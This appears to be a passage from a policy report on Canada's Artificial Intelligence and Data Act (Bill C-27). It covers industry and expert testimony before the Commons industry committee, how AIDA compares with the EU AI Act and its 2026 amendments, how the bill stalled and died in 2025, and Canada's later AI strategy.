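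Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, gave the committee nearly the opposite account of the two laws. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, she listed European bans on social scoring, real-time biometric identification, facial recognition databases scraped from the internet, and emotion recognition. She said the minister's amendments had nothing so specific and that the EU also imposed requirements on systems that Canada left out. She concluded that Europeans would have stronger protection from those systems.

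Some of the bans are narrower than her list suggests. The EU's act bans real-time identification only for law enforcement in public places, with exceptions, and emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But AIDA would have allowed all these uses, subject at most to the duties for high-impact systems. She was also right about the gaps in coverage. AI that helps control an electricity grid can be high-risk in Europe, but AIDA's schedule had no class for it. Craig told the committee that Microsoft's own test for sensitive uses covered critical infrastructure, but didn't mention that the schedule left it out.

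The EU also regulated low-risk AI. Article 4 of its act originally required every company that supplied or used AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. A restaurant chain with a simple inventory program therefore had a training duty in Europe that it would not have had under AIDA. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the act, describes other duties that apply even when a system is not high-risk, such as marking AI-generated images, audio, video and text.

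Canadian lawyers disagreed about how AIDA compared overall with the EU's act. McCarthy Tétrault's *10 Key Takeaways* called AIDA's scope narrower, while *The Canadian AIDA and the EU AI Act* found the two laws "increasingly aligned" after the minister's amendments. They disagreed largely because they counted different things. AIDA bound fewer kinds of organisation and banned nothing, but it covered more of the everyday AI that private companies use. Since Craig was speaking about those companies, her claim was fair for many of them, but it was not true of the two laws as a whole.

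### Compatibility after the EU's 2026 changes

The European Union has since moved to amend the law that Craig wanted Canada to match. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments that it had already negotiated with the member states. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, as were the national oversight bodies, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The European Commission had proposed delaying the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

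Some of the changes resemble what Microsoft asked Canada for. In the EU, AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The amendments exclude AI meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. Craig's package routing and Perkins's seafood sorter are examples. The amendments also soften the training duty, so companies need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Commission can also limit particular requirements where product safety law already gives equal protection.

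The amendments also made the EU's rules stricter in one area by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Craig had wanted Canada to deal with deepfakes outside AIDA.

These changes make it harder to say what compatibility with the EU would have required. Champagne told the committee in September 2023 that aligning key definitions with the EU's act would help Canadian AI companies reach foreign markets. Microsoft went further and wanted companies to be able to use the same safety work in several countries. Raso (2025) argues in *Interoperable AI Regulation* that the word "interoperability" helps different groups talk to each other even though each means something different by it. Champagne's amendments brought AIDA closer to the European rules on when duties began and when a modified system counted as new. But a company that had met every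 European requirement for a general-purpose model would still have needed AIDA's third-party assessment, and AIDA did not require the EU to accept the result.

Canada could have followed some of the later European changes without returning to Parliament. Cabinet could have narrowed a high-impact class by regulation, or given companies more time to bring existing systems into compliance. But Canada would have needed a new act to change the definition of a general-purpose system or to ban a type of AI outright. Cabinet also did not have to keep the schedule in line with Europe's. As Sookman noted, the factors it had to consider when changing the schedule did not include compatibility with the laws of Canada's trading partners.

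## Whether to pass the bill, and how it died

The witnesses who appeared in February 2024 mostly agreed that Canada should regulate AI, but they disagreed about what to do with AIDA. Some wanted Parliament to pass it soon and improve it later. The large technology companies wanted changes first, though not the same ones, and two critics wanted to remove AIDA from Bill C-27. The industry committee never chose among these options. It spent its time on the privacy part of the bill and had almost certainly not voted on any clause of AIDA when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025 and the bill died.

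### The case for speed

Champagne had already urged the committee to pass the bill without delay. Two days before Microsoft testified, Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Montreal AI institute Mila and one of the world's most cited computer scientists, explained why speed mattered. He told the committee that AI as capable as humans across a broad range of tasks could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). He expected AIDA to become enforceable only about two years after it passed. Since nobody knew how much time there was, he thought an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than no law.

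Bengio still wanted changes, including a registry that would start as soon as the bill passed. Developers of systems above a certain level of capability would use it to report their safety measures to the government, and regulators could use that information to set the conditions for permits. He also wanted developers to show that a system was safe before they finished training it, and he wanted the list of high-impact uses to include threats to national security. The permits resemble the licences Microsoft had proposed in its paper for the most capable models. But Bengio and Craig disagreed about general-purpose AI. When Perkins described the seafood company in his riding to Bengio too, and asked whether the general-purpose rules went too far, Bengio said no.

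His argument for passing an imperfect law is stronger for some of AIDA's flaws than for others. Cabinet could have changed the list of high-impact uses by regulation, but only Parliament could have narrowed the definition of a general-purpose system. Without something like his registry, passing the bill quickly would have done little to protect anyone during the two years it would have taken to write the regulations.

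Two other witnesses on Bengio's panel also called for urgency. Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI research strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, said regulation would help innovation by giving companies stability and making their products easier to sell abroad. Craig told the committee almost the opposite two days later, and neither offered figures. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, argued that Canada needed strong standards of its own to have any influence over international ones. She also wanted the AI and Data Commissioner to be fully independent of the industry department, which both funded and regulated AI.

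### What the companies wanted instead

At the 7 February hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Microsoft wanted to amend the bill and then pass it. Google took a similar position. Its witness, Patell, suggested that the bill list factors for deciding which systems were high-impact, such as the severity and likelihood of harm and the number of users. Regulators for each sector would then apply them. When Turnbull asked whether Parliament needed to act fast, she quoted the proverb that those who want to go far should go together, and said Canada should work with its international partners.

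Meta preferred the original bill to the minister's amendments. Curran said the June 2022 text was "actually quite good and quite workable" because it left the details to regulations, which Canada could have written later to match what the G7 and the OECD agreed on. In her view, the amendments settled those details too early and could leave Canada with rules unlike other countries'. She still wanted Parliament to move quickly, partly to maintain public confidence in AI.

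This would have given companies flexibility but required Parliament to pass a law without knowing what it covered. Perkins complained that the original bill had left everything except the penalties to regulation. Meta also had a particular reason to dislike the amendments, because they made the systems that moderate and rank posts on its platforms high-impact. Going back to the original bill would not have satisfied Microsoft, because that version already contained the criminal penalties Craig opposed.

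Curran acknowledged that the four companies on the panel could afford to comply with almost anything. She said that Meta might decide not to launch some products in Canada, but that the main damage would be to the Canadian AI industry.

Foster, of Amazon Web Services, doubted that one law could work for the whole economy. She called the attempt "a bit of a fool's errand", because the risk from an AI system depends on its data, its users and the people it affects. She wanted regulators that already understood the risks in their own fields, such as Health Canada in medicine and the federal financial regulator in banking, to regulate AI there first. The United Kingdom was taking this approach. She accepted that Canada would eventually need a general law to fill the gaps.

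Garon asked whether Health Canada, which sometimes had trouble regulating medicines, had the expertise, and whether the Chief Electoral Officer could be ready for an election a year away. Foster replied that these regulators could act sooner than the government could pass AIDA, write the regulations and build the same knowledge. She had a good point about timing, but some of the uses that worried the department most have no obvious specialist regulator. For example, no equivalent of Health Canada oversees a shop's choice of software for ranking job applicants.

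Foster also wanted the committee to hear from Canadian companies that used AI but were not in the AI business, including farms, manufacturers, banks and energy companies. Weigelt made a similar request. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that businesses had only one hearing on the amended AIDA. Witness testimony ended on 14 February 2024, a week after the four companies appeared, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, published on Mondaq.

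### The case for starting again

Jim Balsillie, who had helped build the BlackBerry smartphone business and later founded the Centre for Digital Rights, told members on the last panel that AIDA needed "a complete restart". In the committee's *Evidence, Number 111* (2024), he argued that the government had drafted the bill without consulting the public, and that the department should not write the next version alone. He said the department had a conflict of interest because it was promoting and investing in AI while writing the rules for it, and gave the example of its funding of AI projects for supporters of AIDA such as Bengio.

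Balsillie also rejected Bengio's reason for hurrying. He thought talk of AI threatening humanity's existence distracted from existing harms, such as mass surveillance, misinformation and discrimination in housing. He said a bad law passed in a rush would make the public more afraid of AI by showing that the government could not control it. He wanted a commissioner who answered to Parliament and a right for people to contest the use of AI on them.

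Tessono, on the same panel, also recommended taking AIDA out of Bill C-27 so that the government could consult the public and improve the act. She pointed out that the government had committed to developing laws in cooperation with Indigenous peoples, and said it had not done so with AIDA. She wanted a parliamentary committee to review any law regularly once it was in force, with public hearings, and the minister to respond to each review within 90 days.

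The critics and the companies gave conflicting accounts of whom the government had consulted. All four companies said or believed that it had not consulted them before tabling the bill. Perkins said Champagne claimed 300 meetings since then, mostly with academics and think tanks. Balsillie, citing an earlier witness, said the government had exaggerated the number and had listened to industry far more than to civil society. The accounts differ partly because the companies were talking about the months before June 2022 and Balsillie about the period afterwards. But Perkins and Balsillie can't both be right about who attended most of the later meetings.

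Starting again would have taken a long time. A new bill would have had to go through first and second reading before it reached the committee, and the law required a federal election by October 2025.

### Whether to trust the companies

Masse saw the bill as a choice between trusting the government and trusting the industry. He questioned the other companies, as well as Microsoft, about their past fines. The US Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook US$5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their personal data, and European authorities had fined Amazon almost US$900 million over privacy. He asked whether Canadians had suffered the same violations and whether any of the money had come to Canada. Curran promised to find out, and Foster said she did not know the details.

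Masse then asked DeVries about Google's tracking of people who thought they were browsing privately, which he said had led to a US$5 billion fine. The US$5 billion was actually the amount plaintiffs had sought in a private lawsuit. DeVries said the settlement applied only in the United States, but Google had changed its explanation of private browsing for users everywhere. Masse complained that Canadians used the same products as Americans but didn't get the same compensation.

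Masse saw the same problem in the companies' calls for international agreement. When he asked about Canada's planned 3% tax on digital services, all four favoured a coordinated international approach. Masse said that an OECD agreement could take another decade, and that he had heard in Washington that the companies were lobbying US senators to oppose Canada's tax. He worried that waiting for other countries to agree on AI rules could also mean waiting indefinitely.

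The fines are a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises, and Curran herself told Garon that self-regulation was not the right approach. But the fines do not show whether AIDA's definitions were too broad, because a company with a bad privacy record can still be right that a bill covers inventory software by mistake.

So many changes to other laws had been suggested in the discussion that Garon suspected the companies did not want regulation. He listed the Criminal Code and the acts on elections, copyright, patents and health, among others, and said that amending them all would take endless work. He asked each company to send the committee a list of the statutes it wanted to change. Foster called that "a significant undertaking".

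Garon's list was a little unfair to the witnesses, because members had raised many of the subjects themselves. Williams, for instance, had asked about deepfakes and copyright. But Garon had identified a weakness in the proposal to regulate sector by sector. Although it sounded quicker than AIDA, nobody on the panel had worked out how many laws it would involve.

### Stuck on the privacy part

The committee began voting on the bill clause by clause on 8 April 2024, starting with clause 2, which contained the whole of the proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act. AIDA came much later in the bill. The minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology show that the first amendment, a technical change to how the bill referred to a schedule, passed by six votes to five. Lightbound then congratulated the members on finishing "the first of 156 amendments on clause 2",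 according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

The industry committee worked on the bill until 29 May and then put it aside until September. When it came back to the bill, members were still on the Conservative amendment they had been debating in the spring.

That amendment was about the bill's proposed privacy tribunal. The Conservatives wanted to remove the tribunal and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly, with any challenge going to the courts. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Perkins called the tribunal an extra layer of bureaucracy. The government had defended the tribunal, but The Wire Report, a trade publication, wrote that it was unlikely to survive the committee.

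On 23 September the industry committee agreed to study credit cards for two weeks, then return to Bill C-27 on 21 October and finish it. No other study was to interrupt the bill "unless otherwise determined by the committee", an exception Perkins added to the motion.

Three days later, Masse suggested pausing the debate on the tribunal because the government had promised to come back with a new position. Perkins used the time to propose a study of electric vehicle subsidies. Lightbound let the department's officials leave soon after debate on that motion began, and the committee did not return to the tribunal at that meeting. Garon said the committee was "completely stuck" and accused the Conservatives of blocking everything because they expected to be in power soon.

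In another motion, recorded in the industry committee's minutes, Perkins alleged that Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten meetings on the clauses to prevent changes that the Privacy Commissioner had recommended. He also noted that Champagne was blaming the opposition for the delay. Perkins withdrew the motion, and the committee agreed to write to Champagne, asking him to be more careful when he spoke publicly about its work.

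The government had still not presented its new position by 21 November. In the committee's *Evidence, Number 146* (2024), Masse asked "where the hell" the amendments were. Perkins said that all three opposition parties had told Champagne what they needed, including changes to both the tribunal and AIDA, and that Champagne had promised to respond. Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, said the government was "working very diligently" on options.

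By then the House had ordered the committee to study competition in electronic money transfers by 17 December, which left no time for the bill in 2024. Turnbull wanted to return to Bill C-27 straight afterwards, but members voted six to five to look first at a government loan to the satellite company Telesat. Masse said he would assume that the government had abandoned the bill. He had a proposal ready to split it so that the privacy part could go to the Senate without AIDA, but the bill was not split.

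Mondaq counted 31 meetings on the bill and 69 witnesses, but only 11 amendments considered (eight Conservative, two government and one New Democrat). Clause 2 alone had 156 amendments, so the committee could hardly have reached AIDA. Neither Microsoft's requests nor the minister's November 2023 amendments to AIDA came to a vote.

The records support several explanations for the delay. The parties disagreed about the tribunal, the government did not deliver the changes it had promised, and the committee kept taking up other work. Members' claims about motives are harder to verify. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner, for example, guessed that Champagne was too busy preparing to run for the Liberal leadership. Champagne announced in January 2025 that he would not run.

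AIDA was part of the problem, since the opposition wanted changes to it too. But the committee was stuck arguing about the privacy part of the bill, and AIDA had to wait because the government had put three laws into one bill. There is little sign that the technology companies' objections stopped the bill.

### The end of the session

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberals had chosen a new leader. At his request, the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March. The prorogation halted every bill still before Parliament and ended the committee's work on Bill C-27 (Gowling WLG, 2025).

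Prorogation ends a session of Parliament without an election. The House can agree in the next session to revive a government bill at the stage it had reached, so Bill C-27 could have returned to the committee in the spring. That became impossible on 23 March, when the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election and the Governor General dissolved Parliament a day before it was due to return. Any new AI bill would have to start from the beginning.

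### Canadian AI policy since then

Carney's Liberals won the election, and in May 2025 Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. In a speech the following month, Solomon said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He said it would have to re-examine AIDA in the new circumstances, and that his own regulatory priorities were privacy and data protection.

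The government published its national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, after months of delay. The strategy, called "AI for All", prioritizes stronger data protection and wider use of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy*). It includes $2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*).

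The strategy also promised legislation. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust* that the government planned to deal with concerns such as chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, in which a company uses customers' data to set each one's price. AIDA would have covered some of this, since its high-impact uses included decisions about what an individual pays for a service, and many chatbots would have counted as general-purpose systems. Laws on particular problems are closer to what Foster recommended in 2024, though they do not rule out a general AI law later.

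Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, described the Carney government's AI strategy as centred on jobs, sovereignty and the adoption of AI. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that both the Conservatives and independent experts found the 50-page document "very short on details". The government has also returned to privacy reform, reportedly in Bill C-36.

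Solomon has continued to emphasise adoption. In an interview with Nichols (2026) in *Q&A*, he described AI as a foundational technology and argued that Canada needed digital services under its own control. Microsoft addressed the same concern in December 2025, when it announced that it would invest more than $7.5 billion in Canada over two years and made commitments on cybersecurity and on keeping Canadian data in the country. Those commitments covered control of Canadian data but not the questions about high-impact AI and criminal penalties that Craig had raised in 2024.
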